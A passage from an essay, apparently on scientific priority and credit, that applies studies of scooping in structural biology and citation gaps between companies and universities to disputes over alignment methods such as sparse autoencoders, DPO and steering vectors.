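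The citation gap also grew with the delay. When the two structures became public within a month of each other, the papers were cited equally on average. With a delay of eight months, the loser had about half as many citations as the winner. Some of this may be the losing team's choice, since a team that cares less about a project may also take longer to publish it.

In the five years after a race, scientists on losing teams received 20% fewer citations to their other papers. Those who had been publishing for seven years or less received 34% fewer, and were also 12% less likely to publish again in the life sciences. This supports the worry that being scooped hurts an early-career outside researcher more than an established group.

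Hill and Stein also looked at teams that had collected their data but hadn't yet uploaded a structure when a rival's came out. The teams that carried on took 1.4 years longer than those beaten after uploading. They tended to add more proteins, write more about what the protein does, and were more likely to use a technique that builds on a known structure. Their papers were no longer independent of the winner's work and often weren't about quite the same thing. Teams that gave up before uploading don't appear in the data, so Hill and Stein couldn't test Merton's idea that many lone discoverers had rivals who quit.

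### What scientists expected

Hill and Stein asked structural biologists to imagine that they had just finished a very promising project when a competitor beat them with a paper in *Science*. The 822 respondents were far too pessimistic about the consequences. The last column of the table covers races closer to this scenario, in which the losing team found out early and at least one of the papers appeared in *Science*, *Nature* or *Cell*.

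| | Scientists' average guess | All projects or races | Races like the imagined one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of being scooped before publication | 27% | 3% | 8% |
| Chance of still publishing afterwards | 67% | 85% | 98% |
| Citations lost compared with the winner | 59% | 21% | 13.5% |

Only 9% of the scientists contacted replied, and those who worry about being scooped may have been more likely to reply. Some may also have counted rival papers that overlapped with theirs less closely than the study required. Still, the gap is large. If alignment researchers are equally pessimistic, they may be rushing or hiding their work to avoid a loss that is usually moderate.

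### Reputation

Hill and Stein divided the teams into high and low reputation using the predicted citations described above. In races between two teams of similar reputation, the winner received about 55% of the pair's citations. The winner's share was 65% when a high-reputation team beat a low-reputation one, and 46% when the low-reputation team won, so the high-reputation team received more citations even when it came second.

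Assuming the two effects add up, we can estimate each one. The average of 65% and 46% is 55.5%, so coming first adds about 5.5 percentage points to an even split. The results for the well-known and lesser-known winners lie 9.5 points on either side of that average, so reputation mattered nearly twice as much as coming first.

Hill and Stein found very little difference in quality between the better-known teams' work and the other teams' work, judging by the precision of the data and how well each team's model fitted them. These measures don't cover how well a paper is written or how much it explains, so the better-known teams might still have done better work. Reputation here means a team's record and the standing of its university, so the comparison doesn't show whether people favour companies over universities or the reverse.

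### Finding discoveries by how later papers use them

The Protein Data Bank is unusual, and most fields have no such record of who was working on what. Kim, Kojaku and Ahn (2025), in *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness*, looked for simultaneous discoveries using only citations. Their method gives each paper two lists of numbers, a past vector $p$ for the work it draws on and a future vector $f$ for the work that draws on it. A program starts at one paper, moves to one of its references, then to one of that paper's references, and so on. After many such walks, training adjusts the vectors to predict which older papers turn up soon after a given one:

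$$\Pr(j \mid i) = \frac{e^{f_j \cdot p_i}}{\sum_k e^{f_k \cdot p_i}}$$

Here $i$ is the newer paper, $j$ is an older one that the walk reaches from it, and the sum covers every paper in the dataset. If the same later papers lead back to two older ones, training pulls the future vectors of both older papers towards the same past vectors, so the two future vectors end up pointing in nearly the same direction. So if two papers have very similar future vectors, later researchers use them in much the same way.

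Kim and colleagues tried this on physics papers from the journals of the American Physical Society. The method correctly matched known cases such as the J/ψ particle, which two teams announced on the same day in 1974. They then listed the 18,417 pairs of papers from the same year whose future vectors were closest. They checked 80 of the papers by hand, all with more than 300 citations, and judged that 64 belonged to simultaneous discoveries. Of these, 34 had an independent counterpart by other people, and the other 30 were by authors who had spread one discovery over several papers.

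Of the 80 papers checked, 16 (one in five) were false matches. Another 30 were by the same authors, who had no rival, so they don't help in studying priority. That leaves 34, or about 43%. The rate for the rest of the list is unknown, since the 80 papers are only about 0.2% of the candidates. It is probably lower, because the 80 are the most cited papers and the method has less data to work with when a paper has few citations. The check also doesn't measure how many real cases the method missed. For example, the method could never match a December paper with one from the following January.

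The check for independence is also weak. The 34 papers qualified because their authors mentioned the similar work, but a mention shows only that they knew of it by the time they published. The two sparse-autoencoder papers of 2023 would probably have passed, even though members of the two groups had read each other's drafts. SLiC-HF and DPO, which look much more independent, might have failed because neither paper mentions the other. The method could produce a useful list of alignment cases to investigate, but someone would still have to read the acknowledgements and check the dates.

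### How much carries over to alignment

A protein has one correct structure, so two teams that solve it have made the same discovery. Two alignment methods are rarely that similar. If people cite DPO more than SLiC-HF, for example, they may just prefer the method. The four methods from spring 2024 that grew out of DPO's equation are mathematically closer to each other. But Nvidia published its version inside a report on a large language model, which many people will cite for the model, so comparing citation counts would be misleading even among these four.

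Bikard's 23% is the hardest number to apply to alignment, because patents matter little in the field. His explanation might still apply, though it could favour either side. People may trust a lab's methods because the lab uses them in real products, but they can check outside work more easily when it comes with code and uses public models, as the September 2023 paper did.

Most of the penalty that Hill and Stein measured came through journals, in a field where 80% of the scientists they surveyed rarely or never share preprints. In alignment, preprints and forum posts usually come out before peer review, and conference rules partly protect a group that comes second by a few weeks. Both facts suggest that the penalty for losing a close race is smaller in alignment. Hill and Stein's results for short delays also suggest a smaller penalty, although their study excluded races with a gap of less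 than two weeks. That rule would have excluded DPO and SLiC-HF, but not the sparse-autoencoder papers, which came out about three weeks apart.

In both cases, the paper that came out second became better known. Reputation may explain this for the sparse autoencoders, since Anthropic was much more prominent than the outside group. It doesn't explain DPO well, because SLiC-HF came from Google. Hill and Stein's reputation result still probably transfers to alignment better than their other findings, since alignment researchers also have more papers than they have time to read, and a familiar name is an easy way to choose.

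Secrecy is a bigger obstacle. The Protein Data Bank lists finished projects even when the team never publishes, but no such record exists for frontier labs. Suppose outsiders beat a lab to publication ten times, and the lab's unpublished version is better in five cases and worse in five. If the lab publishes only the better ones, the lab's paper will be stronger in every pair that anyone can study. The lab's papers would then get more citations, which would look like favouritism towards labs even if people judged each paper fairly.

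ICLR's public submissions are probably the closest thing alignment has to the Protein Data Bank. Two groups that submit the same method by the same deadline can't have built on each other's submissions, and the rejected papers stay visible. Someone could collect such pairs and compare how often each paper was later cited. But the sample would miss work that labs publish only on their own websites, including some of the best-known work in these disputes.

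## Citation counts and citation habits

The easiest way to compare two papers is to count how many later papers cite each one. A large count is good evidence that a paper influenced people, but much weaker evidence about who had an idea first, partly because company papers tend to get more citations than university papers.

### The gap between companies and universities

In *Ethical Considerations and Statistical Analysis of Industry Involvement in Machine Learning Research*, Hagendorff and Meding (2020) examined 10,772 papers published from 2015 to 2019 at NeurIPS, ICML and CVPR, the leading computer vision conference. They used citation counts from 29 March 2020. In every year, the median company paper had more citations than the median university paper. The gap was widest for 2015, but they warn that counts for very recent papers are unreliable because citations build up slowly.

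They sorted the papers by searching the affiliations for terms such as "Google" or "University". OpenAI isn't on their list of companies, so a paper by OpenAI and a university would have counted as academic. The outside group's sparse-autoencoder paper of September 2023 would have matched neither list.

In *Industry and Academic Research in Computer Vision*, Kotseruba, Papagelis and Tsotsos (2021) checked affiliations more carefully, correcting many by hand. They covered 14,686 papers from five computer vision conferences between 2010 and 2019, and counted only citations between these papers. They grouped nonprofits and government laboratories with universities. The percentages and averages below come from their totals.

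| Authors | Papers | Share of papers | Share of citations | Citations per paper | Papers with a code link |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Academic only | 10,739 | 73% | 67% | 10.1 | 17% |
| Academic and company | 3,399 | 23% | 25% | 11.7 | 20% |
| Company only | 548 | 4% | 8% | 23.5 | 13% |

Papers written entirely at companies were therefore cited more than twice as often as academic ones. A few highly cited papers can greatly raise an average like this, and two of the ten most cited papers came from companies alone. If those two had 1,500 citations each (an invented figure), leaving them out would lower the company average from 23.5 to about 18, still well above the academic average. Hagendorff and Meding instead used medians, which a few famous papers barely affect.

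Kotseruba and colleagues considered two explanations for the gap. Published code attracts citations, but company papers were no more likely to come with code. Researchers also find references in the papers they read, so a habit of citing companies might spread from paper to paper. To test this, they took the papers that cited company work and counted how many had a neighbour in the citation network that had already done so. They then shuffled the dates 100 times and counted again. If the habit was spreading, the count should be higher with the real dates. It was slightly higher from 2012 to 2014 and after 2017, but the difference was too small to explain the gap.

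*The complementary contributions of academia and industry to AI research* (Liang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) used a much larger sample of hundreds of thousands of AI conference papers from 1995 to 2020. Papers published in 2015 by company teams were 74% more likely than those by university teams to be in the most cited tenth five years later. If 9% of university papers reached the top tenth, for example, about 16% of company papers would have.

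They also modelled citations three years after publication, using 149,303 papers. Leaving out the terms for field, year and seniority, their model is

$$\log(\text{citations}) = a + t + 0.079 \times \text{authors} + 0.025 \times \text{average h-index}$$

where $t$ depends on whether the team came from companies, universities or both. Before any adjustments, $t$ was 0.263 higher for company teams than for university teams. In the full model the difference was 0.184, so the adjustments account for about 30% of the gap. What remains is about as large as the difference the model associates with two or three extra authors (0.184/0.079 ≈ 2.3), or with seven points of average h-index.

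*Towards Monosemanticity* has nineteen more authors than the outside group's paper. If the link between team size and citations held for teams that large, team size would predict a much bigger difference in citations than affiliation would. It may not hold, since academic computer vision papers averaged only 4.5 authors in 2019.

Company teams also cite other company teams more than one would expect, which Liang and colleagues call an "industry bubble". University teams favour other university teams less strongly. The bubble can't explain most of the gap in computer vision, though. Papers in that network cited 11 others on average, so the 548 company papers probably made about 6,000 citations, but company papers received 12,875. Even if company teams had cited only each other, more than half of those citations would have come from papers with at least one academic author.

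All three samples end by 2020, before Anthropic existed and before the disputes over sparse autoencoders, DPO and steering vectors. The gap may have grown or shrunk since then. None of the samples is specific to alignment.

### Why the most cited paper may not be the first

Some of the evidence that companies lead the field is about adoption more than invention. Hagendorff and Meding searched their papers for "adversarial" and "reinforcement", two fashionable topics at the time. They estimated that universities took up these topics about two years after companies did, and concluded that companies set research trends. But "adversarial" was popular partly because of the generative adversarial network, which Ian Goodfellow and colleagues at the Université de Montréal introduced in 2014.

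Companies can also afford larger experiments, and other researchers have good reason to cite the most thorough test of a method, whoever thought of it. In a list of notable AI models, Liang and colleagues counted 25 from company teams and two from university teams in 2022. But the list included only models with at least 1,000 citations, so it isn't independent evidence that company work deserves its citations.

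Hiring also raises labs' citation counts. Hagendorff and Meding point out that companies recruit academics who are already successful and who might have been cited just as often if they had stayed in academia. When Kotseruba and colleagues ranked researchers by their position in the network of co-authors, 20% of the top 100 had a company affiliation in 2010, and nearly 60% did by 2019. After Hoagy Cunningham moved to Anthropic, citations to his later work counted for the lab, though he had learned to train sparse autoencoders elsewhere.

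A famous name on the title page probably explains only part of the gap. Liang and colleagues found that, among papers companies and universities wrote together, those with first and last authors from companies were the most likely to be highly cited, while those with first and last authors from universities were less likely to be. All these papers had a company's name on them, so the name alone can't account for the difference. Companies may choose projects that more people can use, or promote a paper harder when their own staff led it. Anthropic, for example, announced *Towards Monosemanticity* on its main website and turned a feature from the follow-up into a public demonstration.

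In the same study, Liang and colleagues measured novelty by how unusual a paper's combination of references was. By this measure, the median university paper in 2020 was 2.8 times as novel as the median company paper, and the universities' advantage remained after the researchers adjusted for team size, seniority and field. But a paper can combine references in an unusual way without containing a new idea. One of the highly novel papers they mention applied Bayesian neural networks to chest X-rays, which brings together two fields without necessarily inventing anything in either. The measure also depends on what authors choose to cite. A team that unknowingly rediscovers an old idea won't cite the earlier work, so its references won't reveal the rediscovery.

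Liang and colleagues were surprised that the more novel papers had fewer citations, because studies of other fields had found the opposite. They suggest that a paper nobody notices early is soon out of date because AI moves so fast. Alternatively, a little-known paper may inspire a famous one, and later researchers may cite only the famous one, so the original's citation count stays low even if it was influential.

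### One paper under several names

A citation count is also accurate only if the database can tell when two references point to the same paper. Two publications show how this can go wrong. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes a model built at Guide Labs, a company that designs language models to be easier to understand. *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (Jacopin, 2026) tests whether small language models plan their rhymes in advance. Both cite the two sparse-autoencoder papers of autumn 2023 and Anthropic's 2024 follow-up, but their reference lists differ.

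| | Madsen and colleagues | Jacopin |
|---|---|---|
| Outside group's paper, first author | Robert Huben | Hoagy Cunningham |
| Where and when it appeared | ICLR, 2024 | arXiv, 2023 |
| Its third author | Logan Smith | Logan Riggs |
| Its title | As published | With "linguistic" added before "features" |
| *Towards Monosemanticity* | Twice, in "Transformer Circuits Thread, 2(5):6" | Once, in "Anthropic Research" |
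| *Scaling Monosemanticity*, authors | Adly Templeton alone | Templeton and others |

Most of the differences in how the outside paper is cited have innocent causes, such as the change in author order between the preprint and the conference version. But a program that doesn't match the two versions will split the paper's citations between two records. Suppose 600 papers cite the preprint, 400 cite the conference version and 800 cite Anthropic's paper. The outside paper has more citations in total, but a ranking that doesn't combine its two records will put Anthropic's first.

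Programs often match titles by edit distance, the number of characters one must add, delete or change to turn one title into the other. Kotseruba and colleagues used this method and accepted a match only if the titles were similar enough. The extra word in Jacopin's list, with its space, adds 11 characters to a title of 73, so the distance is 11, or 13% of the longer title. A program that allows differences of up to 20% will match the two, but one that allows only 10% won't.

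The duplicate entry has the opposite effect, because a database that counts every entry would give *Towards Monosemanticity* two citations from one paper. Madsen and colleagues also list at least five other works twice, including the report on Meta's Llama 3 models, so they weren't favouring Anthropic. The Transformer Circuits Thread is a website, but the volume and page numbers make it look like a journal.

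Citations can also omit or misname individual authors. More than twenty people wrote *Scaling Monosemanticity*, including Cunningham, so an entry that names only Templeton hides the link between the outside group and Anthropic. Jacopin's entry for the steering preprint by Alex Turner's team uses an earlier title, *Activation Addition*, and lists "Monte Balesni" instead of Monte MacDiarmid. Anyone tracing ideas through shared authors would miss MacDiarmid's link to *Scaling Monosemanticity*.

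### Comparing the sparse-autoencoder papers

Comparing the two 2023 papers' citation counts fairly would require combining the outside paper's records, removing duplicate entries, and taking both counts from the same database on the same day. Even then, the totals wouldn't show what people credited each paper with.

Madsen and colleagues, for example, cite only Anthropic's paper for sparse autoencoders in their introduction. When they discuss ways of linking a model's output to concepts, they cite the outside group and a later OpenAI paper for the same technique. In their paragraph on steering, they cite only the outside group. Jacopin cites the two 2023 papers side by side. In a database without errors, each publication would add one citation to each 2023 paper's total, although Madsen and colleagues divide the credit differently from Jacopin.

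Neither reference list includes the December 2022 report by Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge, although the outside group built on it and Bricken and colleagues credit its authors for focusing on sparse autoencoders. Two lists are far too few to show how common such omissions are. But this one is what we would expect if influence in AI is often indirect, as Liang and colleagues suggest, and researchers cite the 2023 papers because they learned the method there.

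A better measure, such as PageRank, could recover some of this credit by giving more weight to citations from important papers. Kotseruba and colleagues also ranked papers this way, and academic teams wrote 67 of the decade's top 100, close to their 73% share of all papers. Under PageRank, the December report would gain a great deal from being cited in *Towards Monosemanticity*, even if few later papers mentioned it.

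This works only if the database includes the report, and many databases would leave it out because it is a forum post. Kotseruba and colleagues identified papers by DOI, a permanent code that publishers assign, and couldn't find one for nearly 10% of the references in their sample. Some of these failures were matching errors, but others involved preprints, technical reports and blogs, which often had no DOI. Alignment researchers publish much of their work in these forms. When they built their network, Kotseruba and colleagues also left out every cited work outside the five conferences, which removed roughly three-quarters of the references. A similar network built from machine learning conferences would include the outside group's ICLR paper but not *Towards Monosemanticity*, which Anthropic published on its own site. The choice of database could therefore determine which paper looks more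 influential.

### New names for old ideas

People sometimes accuse safety researchers of renaming or overlooking earlier work in machine learning, as Jacob Steinhardt did in the 2023 argument over steering vectors. The usual reply is that a new framing of a problem, or a convincing demonstration at scale, is itself a contribution. Anthropic's work on superposition is a good test of both claims because Bricken and colleagues wrote a long section on how it relates to earlier research.

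Disentanglement is the most obvious example of an idea that may have been renamed. It is an older line of research on making networks represent separate properties of their input separately. In a network that processes pictures of faces, for instance, one number might stand for the lighting and another for the angle of the head. This sounds much like getting each neuron to stand for one thing.

Bricken and colleagues argue that an important difference between disentanglement and superposition is the number of properties involved. Disentanglement researchers usually look for as many properties as the network has dimensions. Superposition involves more properties than dimensions, so a network that gave each property its own dimension would have to discard some. In practice, Bricken and colleagues expect a network pushed to do this to represent some features more cleanly and mix others together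 more strongly.

This difference is real, but it doesn't fully answer the charge. Bricken and colleagues concede that some attempts to build networks without superposition can also be seen as attempts at disentanglement. One was Anthropic's 2022 work on an activation function called SoLU, which seemed to make some neurons easier to interpret and others harder. They note that a 2021 paper by Anita Mahinpei and colleagues had found the same kind of problem in a somewhat different setting. So Anthropic had rediscovered part of a known difficulty, and it later credited the people who had reported it first.

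An older method also proved more useful than its place in that section suggests. Among the work on disentanglement, Bricken and colleagues mention Alireza Makhzani and Brendan Frey, who in 2013 made networks sparse by keeping only the strongest few activations and setting the rest to zero. In 2024, OpenAI researchers used this method to train large sparse autoencoders on GPT-4. It let them set the number of active features directly, without the distorting L1 penalty.

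Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic write that their main technique, a way of breaking up activations, "is not new" and call it mathematically identical to dictionary learning. They stress that looking for more features than dimensions makes the problem very different from similar-looking work. That idea also had a precedent in one of the papers they credit, *Sparse Overcomplete Word Vector Representations* (2015) by Manaal Faruqui and colleagues, where "overcomplete" means having more directions than dimensions. Faruqui's team worked with word embeddings. The later step was to apply the idea to a language model's activations, which Sharkey's team had done by December 2022.

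The reply holds up well for what remains, the framing and the demonstration. *Toy Models of Superposition* gave researchers a reason to try an old method on language models, and Sharkey's team cited Anthropic's results as its motivation. Bricken and colleagues describe the goal of *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023) as "a detailed demonstration", which also fairly describes the result. They trained dozens of dictionaries, published examples for every feature, and reported that more training data made the features noticeably sharper. They also compared their features with other people's, and found detectors for German and for title case much like those Logan Smith had already posted. None of this makes the paper the origin of sparse autoencoders, and Anthropic's researchers didn't claim priority for the method but credited others.

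### How sources drop out

Authors can make it harder to tell who was first by leaving a source out, citing only its best-known successor, or citing a survey that discusses it instead. These habits have different causes, and some deserve more blame than others.

Jacopin's paper describes its main tool as a descendant of "sparse dictionary learning applied to transformer activations" and cites the two 2023 papers and *Scaling Monosemanticity* for it. Its reference list doesn't include the 2021 paper by Zeyu Yun and colleagues, who had already applied dictionary learning to a transformer. Jacopin may not have known about that paper, or may have left it out because Yun's team looked for fewer features than dimensions. A short paper about rhyme also doesn't need a full history of its tools, but a reader who relied on this account would date the idea two years too late.

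Authors can fix omissions like this in a later version. In a revision from July 2026, Jacopin corrected three other citations and withdrew a claim to be first, citing a 2026 paper by Michael Hanna and Emmanuel Ameisen. Readers who saw only the original won't know about these corrections.

Turner complained in 2024 that his team got too little credit, but Madsen and colleagues' paragraph on steering gives it some that belongs to Nishant Subramani and colleagues. The paragraph cites Turner's better-known work for "steering vectors" and doesn't mention Subramani's team, which had used that name in the title of a 2022 paper. Madsen's team evidently knew of the earlier paper, because it is in their reference list. The omission is partly excusable, because the paragraph concerns vectors made from contrasting examples, as Turner's were, and Subramani's team mainly used optimization. The citation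 is therefore right for the method, but it misleads readers about where the name came from.

Bricken and colleagues sometimes cite surveys instead of the original papers. They name several disentanglement methods, then refer readers to surveys by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues and by Tilman Räuker and colleagues for the others. This is a reasonable way to save space, and readers can still find the original papers through the surveys. But citation databases count only the citation to the survey, so the citation counts of the people who invented those other methods don't rise.

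Bricken and colleagues refer readers to the related-work section of *Toy Models of Superposition* and another essay from Anthropic's team for earlier research on compressed sensing, sparse coding and much else. Both discuss that research, but in a citation count Anthropic gets the credit for decades of other people's work.
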